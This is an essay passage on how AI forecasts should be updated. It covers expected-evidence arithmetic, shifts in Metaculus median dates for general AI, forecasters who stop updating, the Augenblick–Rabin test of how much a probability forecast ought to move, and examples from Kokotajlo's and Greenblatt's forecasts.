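Anyone who expects to raise a forecast next month already has a reason to raise it now. Suppose the chance of some milestone would be 55% after the release of a strong new model and 25% after a weak one. If a strong model is 90% likely, the forecast today should be 52%. The release of a strong model would then raise the forecast by only three points, because today's forecast already accounts for how likely that was. A weak model would lower it by 27 points.

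Median dates follow a slightly different rule because time passes. If forecasters thought a general AI system equally likely to arrive in any month, the median date would slip by a month for every month without one. It would have moved from July 2032 to June 2033 over those 11 months. On Metaculus, the wait until the median date instead shrank from 83 months to 75, so forecasters behaved as if they had seen some progress towards the goal, though less than 11 months' worth.

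Expected progress could explain most of this. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI rose at about 15 points a year, close to its earlier pace, so anyone who had already extrapolated the index learned little from the rise. The Metaculus question also requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car, and better programming agents are weak evidence of that ability. But METR's time horizon grew faster than its long-run trend, and forecasters who relied on it should have moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

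Alternatively, many forecasters may have stopped updating. Suppose 100 people's dates are spread evenly from 2027 to 2047. If 30 of them, from all parts of the range, move their dates five years earlier and the other 70 never return to the site, the median moves only a year and a half earlier. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Readers can first check how many people revised their forecasts after a major result, and how that group's median compares with the old median. The total number of forecasters doesn't help because it includes people who visited only once. Readers can then check the forecasters' short-term predictions. If the same people correctly predicted the year's test scores, a flat long-range forecast is reasonable. If the scores surprised them and their forecast dates still didn't move, they need a reason to think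 the scores are irrelevant.

Forecasters can also test how much their forecasts move. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that the squared changes in a sound probability forecast should add up, on average, to the reduction in uncertainty. For a question that starts at 50% and ends with a known answer, the total should average 0.25, the same as 25 moves of ten percentage points each. If a set of forecasts hardly moves until the answers are known, either there were no early clues or the forecasters ignored them.

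The rule also applies to forecasts that change often. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times from February 2025 to January 2026, and his group's forecasts then moved earlier three times in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, seven moves would contain at most one change of direction about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of the slow updating that thezvi complained of. Greenblatt started with a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered it during 2025, and in 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put it at just under 30%. A reader who compared only the first and last figures would have seen an almost flat line.
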